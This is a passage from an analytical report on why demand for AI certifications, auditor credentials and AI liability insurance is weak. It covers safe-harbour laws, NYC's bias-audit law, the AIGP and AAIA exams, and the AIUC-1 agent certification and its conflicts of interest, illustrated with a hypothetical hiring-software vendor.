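We can infer little about demand from this delay, because manufacturers have had nothing to buy. But it illustrates how hard it is to build the supply side of a voluntary scheme. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) states that the government will pay nothing to run the programme and that ioXt "accepts the risk of loss". The administrators must share the costs of a label that has no customers yet, and one of them withdrew in August 2025.

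An executive order of June 2025 told the officials who write federal purchasing rules to require the mark on consumer devices by 4 January 2027. Such a deadline can give manufacturers a reason to apply for the mark, but it can't help much while nobody is able to issue it.

### Legal rewards for following a framework

A legislature can also reward companies for meeting a standard without making it compulsory. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family. NTIA has suggested that AI certification could support similar safe harbours if legislators create them.

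Such a law could remove one of Larkfield's reasons to avoid a thorough audit. In the earlier example, the audit file raised Larkfield's chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by one percentage point a year, which brought the cost of certification to $200,000. If a safe harbour cut that chance by two points, it would be worth $100,000 a year and reduce the net cost to $100,000. Larkfield would then need only 5% of its buyers to ask for the certificate, instead of 10%.

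Some states have written similar rewards into AI laws. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, as first passed, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following a recognised risk framework. It named ISO/IEC 42001 as one such framework. Texas has a comparable defence, which refers to the framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

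These laws probably create less demand for certificates than their supporters hope. A company has to follow the framework, but it can do that without paying a certifier, although a certificate might be convenient evidence. The defences apply only to cases brought by the state's attorney general, so they wouldn't protect Larkfield if a rejected candidate sued under ordinary discrimination law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* reports that a task force in Colorado was already working on changes to the law before it took effect. Few companies would buy a three-year certificate for a defence that might disappear.

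### Rules for ordinary AI products

The EU AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk AI systems, but this creates limited demand for certifiers because most providers can assess their own systems. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

The EU has also postponed the duties for recruitment tools and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027. If Larkfield was considering a certificate mainly to prepare for the Act, it can wait 16 months and save $200,000. A certifier that hired auditors for the original date has to pay them in the meantime. Another postponement would be worse, because vendors would start to doubt the next date too.

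New York City went further than the EU on hiring software. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool for employment decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. If the hospital group were in New York, it would have to obtain the evidence that Larkfield's buyers elsewhere rarely ask for.

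The law has produced few visible audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. Some of the others may not use software the law covers, and an employer can decide that its software falls outside the law because a person makes the real decision. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that are breaking the law, so a compulsory audit creates little demand if companies can decide for themselves whether they need one.

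The UK has concentrated on helping suppliers of AI assurance. Its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance announced an £11 million innovation fund and a group of organisations to develop professional standards. Neither measure obliges anyone to buy an audit, although the government had acknowledged in 2024 that demand was below its potential. By contrast, it began requiring Cyber Essentials certificates in its own contracts within months of launching that scheme.

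Public tenders are the obvious place to require AI certificates, but there are few well-documented examples of tenders that exclude vendors without one. European public buyers also have limited freedom to insist on a particular certificate. They generally have to accept an equivalent one, and sometimes other proof that the bidder meets the standard. This protects small vendors but weakens the incentive to get any specific certificate.

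### The case for certification and its main condition

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that regulation set a minimum, standards turn it into technical requirements, and certifiers check whether companies meet them. Certifiers would examine AI systems in use, including whether people benefit from them, and award higher tiers for stronger evidence. Buyers could then compare products, and vendors would have a reason to do more than the law requires.

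The paper answers two objections. The first is that companies lack the necessary data. The paper argues that the leading AI developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. That may be true of the largest developers, but a vendor of Larkfield's size may have run few such tests. The second objection is that law is the more legitimate instrument. The paper argues that legislation is slow and certification can start sooner.

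The researchers take more seriously a third objection, that buyers may not care enough. They accept that price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many decisions. They concede that a label would be "informationally interesting but commercially weak" if it played no part in purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance prices or regulation.

This concession weakens the argument for starting with certification. If certificates matter only once powerful buyers demand them, the hard part is persuading those buyers, and a better label only partly helps with that. SOC 2 is an encouraging precedent for security, because a company suffers directly when its supplier leaks its data. The hospital bears less of the harm from a biased recruitment tool, so it has less reason to require a fairness certificate before buying.

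### Does compulsion improve anything?

Sceptics expect compulsory certificates to produce box-ticking. A vendor that wants to prove its tool is fair has some reason to choose a strict certifier, but one that only needs to qualify for a tender will look for the cheapest way to pass. Papakonstantinou and colleagues similarly say that regulation encourages companies to treat the minimum as the goal. The many Level 1 labels in Singapore's early figures fit this pattern.

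A compulsory certificate also stops helping buyers to compare products, since everything on sale has one, but it can still keep bad products out. In the earlier market of 100 vendors, 80 were trustworthy. If a compulsory test passes all of those and excludes 15 of the other 20, the hospital can be 94% sure that any vendor it finds is trustworthy, without looking for a label. If the test excludes only two, the hospital can be 82% sure, barely more than the 80% without the test, and 98 vendors are paying for certificates.

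The payment-card standard has a mixed record. Verizon, which sells assessments, reported that 55.4% of the organisations it checked between annual assessments were fully compliant in 2016, but only 27.9% were in 2019. Many companies apparently prepared for the assessment and then let their security slip. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months hackers had stolen the details of about 40 million cards. This doesn't mean the standard is useless, because shops might be even less secure without it.

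The Gujarat experiment provides stronger evidence because audits were compulsory for both groups of plants. Auditors therefore had guaranteed customers in both groups, but plants polluted less only where the auditors had a reason to report truthfully.

The buyer's reason for wanting a certificate probably also affects how closely it examines the audit. Browser makers question the audits of certification authorities because their own users suffer if an authority is careless. A hospital that required a bias certificate mainly to satisfy its lawyers would have little reason to ask how the auditors had tested the tool.

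## Certificates for AI auditors and other practitioners

A hospital that cares how an auditor tested Larkfield's tool will also want to know whether the auditor was competent. Certificates for individuals offer evidence of that. The auditor usually pays for the certificate and keeps it when changing jobs, and employers or clients rely on it. An auditor looks for demand for the certificate in job advertisements, pay, licensing rules and contract terms, rather than in tenders as Larkfield does.

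Certificates for individuals also cost much less than certificates for companies. Suppose an exam costs $800 and takes 30 hours of study, which the candidate values at $75 an hour, for a total of $3,050. If the certificate adds $1,000 a year to a salary of $150,000, it pays for itself in about three years. A one-in-ten chance of a job that pays $10,000 more a year would be worth the same on average. Thousands of people could reasonably buy such a certificate in the hope that employers will care about it, so the number of holders is weaker evidence of reliance than it is for a $150,000 company certificate.

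### The software engineering exam that few people took

American states license professional engineers. Candidates generally need an engineering degree, four years of supervised experience and passing scores on two exams: the general Fundamentals of Engineering exam and an eight-hour Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam in their own field. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers, but there was no PE exam in software. Texas stopped accepting experience alone in 2006, and software engineers there then had to take an exam in another branch of engineering.

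Support for a software engineering exam looked strong. More than 60% of the IEEE Computer Society's US members favoured it in a 2008 survey by the society, according to Software Engineer Insider's *Software engineer licensure*. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reported that ten state licensing boards wrote letters of support. The exam opened in 2013.

Only 81 candidates took the software engineering PE exam in its first five annual sittings, and 19 registered for the sixth, according to NCEES, the council of state boards that sets the exams. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 its board decided to withdraw the software exam after the April 2019 sitting. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the numbers of first-time candidates in 2017: 15 in software,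 317 in chemical engineering, and 55 in naval architecture and marine engineering, even though the United States has far more software engineers than naval architects.

The software engineering licence found little demand mainly because hardly anyone needed it. Most engineers work under an industrial exemption in state law, which lets companies decide who does their engineering. Aaron Collins, an engineering dean, explained in IEEE-USA InSight that engineers need a licence to work as consultants or to sign documents for public agencies. Many bridge designers do such work, but very few people who write software do. Tim Miller, who ran the exams at NCEES, told NSPE that "it's tough to get people to take the exam" if the state boards don't regulate the profession.

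The exam's supporters had expected the new route to create demand, but it did not give software engineers a need for a licence. According to NSPE, Lance Kinney, the director of the Texas board, said these engineers had never seen a need for a licence or a way to get one, and that now "they have a real path".

The difficulty of qualifying probably mattered too. Collins pointed out that software engineers first had to pass a general exam, and that many competent ones had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it. Chemical engineers also had to pass it, but it was closer to what they had studied.

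David Vickers, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, described in IEEE-USA InSight the same coordination problem that holds back company certificates. Some public bodies would like to require licensed software engineers, but there are too few for that to be practical, so engineers have no reason to get licensed. He suggested that these bodies first favour bids that promise to use licensed engineers, and require them only once enough engineers are licensed.

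### Security certificates that count towards a job

CISM, a certificate for information-security managers, shows that many people will earn a certificate when employers ask for it. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern IT systems, issues it. More than 100,000 people have earned it since 2002, according to ISACA's *CISM has been earned by more than 100,000 information security professionals*. That total includes people who have since retired or let the certificate lapse.

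In 2005 the US Defense Department began requiring many of its security staff and contractors to hold a certificate from an approved list, which included CISM and the better-known CISSP. CISM is also on the list under the manual that replaced those rules. Contractors bidding for defence work therefore have a reason to hire certificate holders or pay for their staff to take the exam. The rule can't explain all of CISM's success, because many holders work for banks and other private companies, some outside the United States. But it gives the certificate a definite use, which the software licence lacked.

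The main AI certificates have no such use yet. Training Camp's *What Is AIGP* says that the AI governance certificate from IAPP, the International Association of Privacy Professionals, is not on the Defense Department's list. Training Camp's *What Is AAIA* says the same of ISACA's AI audit certificate. Training Camp is probably right, because it sells preparation courses and would benefit if it could say the certificates were listed.

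### The AI certificates on sale

| Certificate | Exam | Price | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP (IAPP) | 100 questions on AI governance, law, development and use | $649 for members, $799 for others | Anyone |
| AAIA (ISACA) | 90 questions on AI governance, operations and auditing | $459 for members, $599 for others, plus $50 to apply | Holders of listed audit or accounting qualifications |

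The AIGP prices come from Tech Jacks Solutions' *IAPP AIGP Certification*, a careers guide. The guide also gives a doubtful figure of about 4,000 AIGP holders worldwide. When IAPP launched the certificate in March 2024, a month before anyone could take the exam, it said that over 4,000 people had signed up for the training. The guide's figure may come from counting those trainees as certificate holders. White's *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* reports that IAPP has now granted more than 100,000 certificates, but that total covers all its certificates, most of which predate the AIGP or concern privacy.

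ISACA launched the AAIA in May 2025, and it is unclear how many people hold it. Two months later, ISACA added six more qualifications that make a candidate eligible, according to its *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*. It may have done this because early demand was disappointing, or just because accountants outside the United States had complained about being left out.

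Other certificates cover audits against ISO/IEC 42001. TRECCERT, a commercial certifier, charges €699 for its lead auditor certificate, with an introductory price of €519, and says it was the first in the world to get such a certificate accredited, by the American body ANAB. In August 2026 PECB (2026) announced that it was the first to get UKAS accreditation for the same kind of certificate, and said that accredited evidence of competence had been "thin on the ground".

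Lead auditors have a more obvious employer than AIGP holders, because certifiers must show that the people they send to companies like Larkfield are competent. But there may not be much work for them. If 350 companies held the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and each needed six days of auditing a year, 14 auditors, each on site 150 days a year, could do all the audits. Even if the true number were ten times higher, 140 auditors would be enough. In practice more people would share the work, since most would also audit against other standards.

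ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation, writes its own criteria for auditing AI systems and trains people to apply them, including in the bias audits that New York City requires. This training is closer to an auditor's daily work than a general governance course is, but the certificate is mainly useful with clients who want an audit against ForHumanity's criteria. It is unclear how many people hold the certificate or whether employers ask for it.

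Professional bodies and course sellers can be hard to tell apart. IAPP and ISACA are membership associations, and ISACA can revoke the certificate of someone who breaks its code of ethics. A company that only sells preparation courses has no such power and loses little if a former student does bad work. But IAPP and ISACA also sell courses and practice questions for their own exams, and PECB delivers courses through more than 2,100 trainers. An issuer that can sell each new candidate both the exam and the teaching has a reason to exaggerate the demand for certificate holders.

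Accreditation offers some protection against this, but not every certificate has it. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four accredited privacy certificates but not the AIGP. The AIGP is fairly new, so its absence doesn't suggest that it failed a check, but an employer would be wrong to assume that the accreditation covers all of IAPP's certificates.

### What employers have said

In IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26*, Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) make the most striking claim about demand, that AIGP holders earn 26% more than people with no certificates. They caution that their results do not necessarily show cause and effect. At least 77% of the more than 1,600 respondents already had an IAPP certificate, so the comparison group can't have been larger than about 370.

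Differences in people's jobs could easily explain the gap. The median respondent who worked on both privacy and AI governance earned $169,700, 38% more than the $123,000 median for those who worked only on privacy. People who already work on AI governance are presumably the most likely to take an exam in it. Location also matters, since respondents in North America earned much more than those in Europe.

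IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* draws on a survey of more than 670 people from spring 2024, when the AIGP exam was only just starting. Only 8% said their organisation was recruiting AI governance professionals. From a list of obstacles to AI governance, 31% chose a shortage of qualified AI professionals (the report's summary puts this at 23.5%) and 13% chose a lack of professional training or certification. Employers seem to have wanted capable people more than certificates, though a certificate could help them find such people.

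The same report quotes Heather Domin, a vice-president at the IT company HCLTech who holds the AIGP, as saying that it "stands out when recruiting new staff". Her comment suggests that a certificate can help a candidate, which is enough to justify spending a few thousand dollars, but it doesn't show that any job requires one. A poll of 3,029 professionals, in ISACA's *Digital trust pros say increased AI skills and knowledge needed* (2025), found that nearly a third of organisations planned to add AI-related jobs within a year, but those jobs may not involve auditing or require a certificate in it.

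### Whether an exam shows that someone can audit

Kim and colleagues developed a method for assessing AI systems, which gives an idea of the skills assessors need. The assessor first establishes who was responsible for each stage of a system's life, then interviews everyone from senior managers to end users, with different questions for each. Next, the assessor examines data, models and test results to score the system and its development against a rubric of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations. Kim's team applied the method to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance.

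A multiple-choice exam can test only some of the skills an auditor needs. Auditing tools and techniques account for 21% of the marks on the AAIA exam, or about 19 of its 90 questions, according to ISACA's candidate guide. A sample question in IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) has candidates choose whether an explainable AI system is one that people can understand, disclose, design or document. That question can probably screen out some people who shouldn't audit Larkfield, but it doesn't test whether a candidate could find age bias in its rankings.

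IAPP is inconsistent about what its certificate proves. The study guide's phrase, "a fundamental understanding of AI governance", seems fair. But IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* says a holder "can ensure safety and trust in the development and deployment of ethical AI", which is far more than an exam with 85 scored questions can establish.

ISACA partly makes up for the limits of its AAIA exam by admitting only people who already have one of more than a dozen audit or accounting qualifications. AAIA holders should therefore know how to gather evidence and question a client. They must also complete ten hours of AI education a year, but ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* does not list auditing an AI system as a requirement.

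A practical exam would be more convincing than a multiple-choice test. Examiners could alter a CV-ranking tool so that it marks down older job applicants, then give each exam candidate two days with the tool and its records. Candidates who missed the bias would fail. The exam would cost much more to run, and examiners would regularly need a new tool because candidates would tell each other what to look for. Examiners would also have to agree on what a competent auditor should find, which is easier for a planted bias than for a weak complaints procedure.

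Even a perfect exam would leave the problem of incentives, as the officially approved auditors in Gujarat showed.

### Proposals for a register

The UK has gone further than most countries in planning a profession of AI auditors. According to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third-party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, the government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting assurance firms. It decided to start with individuals and treat the other two as longer-term goals. Accrediting firms is difficult partly because few technical standards exist to accredit them against, as ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* notes. An exam for individuals has a milder form of this problem, since examiners must also decide what counts as a good audit.

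BCS reports in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* that a consortium launched in 2026 will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map the information that assurance providers need to access. The mapping could be the most useful of these tasks, because even an excellent auditor can do little without Larkfield's data. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps starting with AI auditing, according to ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector*.

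techUK reports that BCS, the British professional body for computing, leads the work on the profession. BCS has relevant experience, but it also has an interest in the outcome, since it would be an obvious candidate to run a register. BCS says in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that its recommendations appear throughout the government's plan.

None of this requires clients to hire registered auditors, so a British register could, like the American software exam, attract wide support but few applicants. The government could reduce that risk by adopting Vickers' suggestion in its own contracts, first favouring bids that use registered auditors and later requiring such auditors. Other countries have mostly left the matter open, and even the White House's 2026 accord with AI companies calls for outside auditors without defining who is qualified.

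### Keeping out the wrong people

A licence, unlike a voluntary register, would bar unlicensed auditors from doing the work. Suppose this made auditors scarcer and raised the certifier's fee for Larkfield from $60,000 to $75,000 a year. Larkfield's total cost would rise to $165,000, and it would need 8.25% of its buyers to ask for the certificate instead of 7.5%. Suppose also that licensed auditors wrongly passed only 10% of untrustworthy vendors instead of 20%. In the earlier market, where 80 of 100 vendors were trustworthy and auditors passed 90% of those, the share of certificate holders that are untrustworthy would fall from about 5% to under 3%, so the hospital should prefer licensing despite the higher fee.

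The cost of a licence is fairly predictable, but whether it would improve audits depends on it selecting people who are good at auditing AI, and nobody yet has much evidence about who they are. An engineer who has spent years building tests for bias can't get the AAIA without an audit or accounting qualification. If the AAIA became a licence, the hospital might lose the person most likely to notice what is wrong with Larkfield's tool. Software engineers had a similar complaint about the general engineering exam.

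Audit methods are also changing quickly, and a licensing exam would give people who passed it a reason to defend the methods they learned. IAPP revised the AIGP in February 2026, less than two years after the first sitting, partly to cover new AI laws. Updating a list of laws is easier than retraining licensed auditors whose main technique no longer works.

For now a voluntary register seems the better option, particularly if it records each auditor's past work as well as exam results. Its operator could send a second auditor to repeat a random sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and remove people whose findings the second audit didn't confirm. It could then learn which backgrounds and methods produce accurate audits before anyone made them licence requirements. Larkfield would have to give the second auditor access, and would probably agree only if its certificate depended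 on doing so.

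## Insurance as a source of demand

If Larkfield's ranking tool marks down older candidates and an auditor misses it, the auditor may lose a client, but Larkfield's insurer may have to pay the candidates. The insurer therefore has a direct reason to want an accurate audit, and it can offer Larkfield cheaper cover for getting one. That could make a certificate worth buying even if the hospital has never heard of it.

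### How a premium can reward a certificate

Suppose Larkfield wants $5 million of liability cover. Assume each of the 80 trustworthy vendors in the earlier market of 100 has a 1% chance a year of a $5 million claim, and each of the other 20 has a 6% chance. An insurer that can't tell the two groups apart expects to pay $100,000 a year per vendor. If it has to collect $1.40 for every dollar of expected claims, it charges each vendor $140,000 a year.

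The insurer asks vendors for a certificate to judge the risk better. If auditors pass 90% of trustworthy vendors and 20% of untrustworthy ones, a certified vendor costs the insurer about $63,000 a year in expected claims, so the insurer can lower the premium to $88,000. Larkfield saves $52,000, which cuts the net cost of its certificate from $150,000 to $98,000. Larkfield then needs 4.9% of its buyers to ask for the certificate, instead of 7.5%.

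An insurer can start rewarding certification on its own. It can give a discount to the only certified vendor in the market and keep selling to the others at the normal price, whereas a hospital that insists on a rare certificate loses most of its bidders. The incentive to get certified also grows with adoption. If all 100 vendors applied, the 24 that failed would be much riskier than average, and the insurer would have to charge them about $303,000, which is $215,000 more than certified vendors would pay. That difference is more than the certificate costs, so vendors would have a reason to get certified even if no buyer asked for it.

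The insurer could also refuse to cover uncertified vendors. Large customers often require their suppliers to carry liability insurance, so without the certificate Larkfield might not be able to get the policy it needs to win a contract.

### What this depends on

A premium reflects only the harm that Larkfield has to pay for. If victims of biased tools won compensation a fifth as often as in the example, the average premium would be $28,000 and the discount about $10,000. Courts are still deciding how much of this harm vendors must pay for. In May 2025 a US judge let age-discrimination claims against Workday, which sells hiring software, go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Workday denies the claims. If vendors start to lose such cases, premiums should rise, and a certificate that lowers them should become more valuable.

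The insurer also has to know that certified vendors make fewer claims. In the example, their yearly risk is about 1.3%, compared with 2% for the average vendor. The insurer would need roughly 2,300 years of cover in each group to detect that difference reliably from claims alone. That could mean insuring 460 certified vendors and 460 average ones for five years, by which time most of the tools would have changed.

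Claims data on AI is also scarce because companies often write off small AI losses themselves, so insurers never see them, according to Rajiv Dattani. He co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI products, and made the point on *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC. AIUC attacks a product in thousands of tests so that insurers can use the failures in place of a claims history. This is a sensible start, but tests can't show how often real attackers will try the same attacks or how much each success will cost.

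Two more conditions are hard to meet for AI. Claims must not all arrive in the same year, and insurers must trust the test enough to change their prices based on it.

### Fire insurers and boiler inspectors

People who want insurers to drive certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as a precedent. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) says that UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Fire insurers backed it because they paid when buildings burned down, so they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, but Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want it to be safe.

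Boiler insurers did the inspections themselves. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold regular inspections together with insurance, and its clients wanted the inspections at least as much as the insurance. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on several measures, including how well they prevent crashes with pedestrians.

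Laws also helped. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and nearly every US state requires car owners to buy insurance. It is therefore hard to say how much insurers would have improved safety on their own.

Fire and boiler policies also paid largely for damage to the client's own property. A factory owner wanted that cover whether or not anyone could sue. The harm from Larkfield's tool falls mostly on job candidates, so Larkfield needs insurance only as far as the law makes it compensate them. Weil makes a similar point about the most advanced AI, and wants governments to require its developers to buy cover.

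Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers reduce risk. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued that insurers can act as private regulators, sometimes better than governments. They can charge riskier clients more, leave clients to pay part of each loss, inspect premises, give safety advice and pay for research. They also have claims data, and lose money if they misjudge a risk.

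Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers often have little reason to make their clients safer. If one insurer pays to find out what makes clients safer, its competitors can use the findings for free. A client that dislikes intrusive inspections can switch insurers when its policy ends. An insurer can also protect itself without making anyone safer, by excluding a risk or capping what it will pay.

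The precedents fit both accounts. Fire insurers backed a common laboratory and car insurers fund a common institute, so they share the cost of research that no single company could keep to itself. Boiler inspection was a service clients were willing to pay for. An AI insurer that spent $2 million developing a good test for age bias would have neither shared funding nor paying clients for the test if its rivals could read the published standard and offer the same discount.

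### What cyber insurers ask, price and verify

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because it also covers a fast-changing technology with a short claims history. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examines the policies, questionnaires and pricing rules that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate. Others adjusted the rate for a company's revenue or industry, and only the more sophisticated ones considered its security practices. The questionnaires included little about how a company's systems depended on each other.

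Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, caused heavy losses in 2020 and 2021. American cyber premiums roughly doubled in a year. Many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password. Security consultants had recommended it for years, but it became more urgent when companies couldn't renew their policies without it.

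Insurers mostly accepted applicants' answers without checking them. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics company, International Control Services, which had said it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers alleged that the company used it only for its firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Certification could have exposed the problem before the company paid a premium, but an insurer that can cancel a policy over a false answer has less reason to pay for checking every answer in advance.

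Experience with cyber insurance suggests that insurers can create strong demand for a particular safeguard without creating much demand for certificates. Cyber insurers asked for multi-factor authentication because they could connect it to claims they were already paying. AI insurers don't have comparable claims data yet, so they may rely more on outside tests at first.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC is trying to build something like UL for AI agents, which do tasks such as answering customers or writing code with little supervision. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). By September 2026 it had raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

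Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six domains. The examples below come from *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, one of the firms that carry out the audits.

| Domain | What auditors look at |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Policies on customer data, access controls, leaks |
| Security | Resistance to attacks such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the agent reads |
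| Safety | Outside testing for harmful outputs, human review of flagged ones |
| Reliability | False statements, unauthorised use of tools |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes, plans for failures |
| Society | Safeguards against cyber attacks, misuse and threats to national security |

An applicant first chooses which agent to certify. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's safeguards and documents, helps fix them, then tests the agent with simulated attacks. An outside auditor then examines the evidence. Sigman says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

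The certificate lasts 12 months, but AIUC repeats the technical tests and updates the standard every quarter. This should make the certificate less likely to go out of date than one that depends on a single yearly visit. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says a revision in January 2026 added controls for agents that speak. But Mindgard, which sells security testing, also says there is no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. A buyer can't tell whether a failure would end the certificate or only start a discussion about repairs.

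Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first authorised auditor. BSI now audits applicants' policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) gained full accreditation in November, after a provisional period in which it completed a witness audit, which is an audit carried out under observation. AIUC accredits these firms itself, so no outside accreditation body checks its judgement the way UKAS or ANAB would for ISO/IEC 42001.

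AIUC-1 comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to examining the product, because testers attack the agent. The hospital would still have to read the details. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors decide what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. He also warns that some of the safety and society controls require only documents.

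The standard may not cover age bias. Mindgard says the society domain includes bias in automated decisions, but Sigman's description of the same domain doesn't mention it. If Sigman's list is complete, Larkfield could pass every simulated attack and still mark down older candidates.

### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents for tasks such as customer support, became the first company with an insurance policy tied to the AIUC-1 certification. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers use, and TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says this includes financial losses from false statements and leaked data.

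Munich Re, the German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, so calling this the world's first AI insurance policy is an exaggeration. The announcement credits unnamed "leading insurers" with providing the cover and gives no price, limit or list of exclusions, so outsiders can't judge how much risk the insurers accepted. A policy with a low limit and broad exclusions would cost everyone involved little and still bring good publicity.

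Larkfield most wants to know whether the certificate would lower its premium. When AIUC launched, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared certified agents to cars with airbags and said they could get better insurance terms. There appears to be no public example of a vendor whose premium fell because it got the certificate, or of a claim paid under one of these policies.

### Who has the certificate

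KPMG's American firm holds a certificate for one of its own AI agents, and names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. All four sell AI products, mostly to businesses. The total number of holders does not appear to be public, and because the scheme is so new, a small number wouldn't mean much.

Supporters often cite the consortium that advises AIUC on the standard. In February 2026, Schellman put its membership at more than 60 security leaders, and KPMG later put it at more than 250. The members work for large companies that buy AI agents, so they could create demand. But joining takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to reject uncertified vendors. Mindgard counts Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the early companies "signing up", although elsewhere it describes both only as contributors to the standard.

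*Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reported mixed reactions among start-up founders when AIUC launched. Zeltser says the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified would be that buyers ask for it, but that certification can help a vendor shape conversations about security even if buyers don't ask.

In October 2026, AIUC found a way to reach many more buyers when it announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' body. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, which many software buyers already request (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). A vendor could have both done together, and purchasing managers wouldn't have to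 learn about AIUC-1 from scratch.

The AICPA's backing doesn't guarantee success, as its WebTrust seal for online shops showed. The joint offering should do better, since it adds to a report that customers already want. But if it succeeds, the demand may come more from purchasing departments than from insurers. ElevenLabs is the only AIUC-1 certificate holder widely known to have bought AIUC's insurance. If most of the others have no policy, AIUC-1 is spreading much as SOC 2 did, and the insurance mainly helps advertise it.

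### Who pays if AIUC is wrong

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings before 2008. Applicants also choose their own auditor. Another problem is that AIUC helps applicants fix gaps and then tests the agents whose safeguards it helped to design. International rules forbid management-system certifiers to advise the clients they certify.

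AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. The strength of this argument depends on how much of those losses AIUC bears.

AIUC probably bears fairly little of the cost of claims. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It acts as a managing general agent, a company that designs policies, sets prices and sells cover on behalf of the insurers who pay the claims. Mindgard names Beazley, a British insurer, as one of AIUC's partners. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists AIUC among the managing general agents in this market. According to Mindgard, AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums, and its contract may add another if claims are low.

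Suppose a certifier passes an untrustworthy vendor. The vendor has a 6% chance of a $5 million claim and buys cover for $88,000. If the certifier were also the insurer, it would make $20,000 on the audit and collect the $88,000 premium, but it would expect to pay $300,000 in claims. Its expected loss of $192,000 would give it a strong reason to be strict.

Suppose the certifier is an agent that gets 20% of the premium as commission and 10% of the insurer's profits. It makes $20,000 on the audit and $17,600 in commission. The insurer expects to lose about $230,000 on this vendor, which reduces the agent's share of profits by $23,000. The agent still comes out nearly $15,000 ahead. Being strict would pay better only if the agent got more than 16% of the profits.

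These percentages are invented, because AIUC's terms don't appear to be public. A share of profits also normally can't fall below zero, so once the insurer has no profit left for the year, further claims would cost the agent nothing immediately. And when a company buys the certificate without the insurance, there are no claims to reduce AIUC's income.

AIUC does face a more serious risk in the long term, because an insurer that keeps losing money on certified agents can stop backing the policies and would be hard to replace. This risk gives AIUC more reason to be careful than an auditor that only collects fees has. The arrangement would be more reassuring if AIUC published its share of losses and the insurers that bear the rest chose who tests the agents.

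### General policies retreat and specialists arrive

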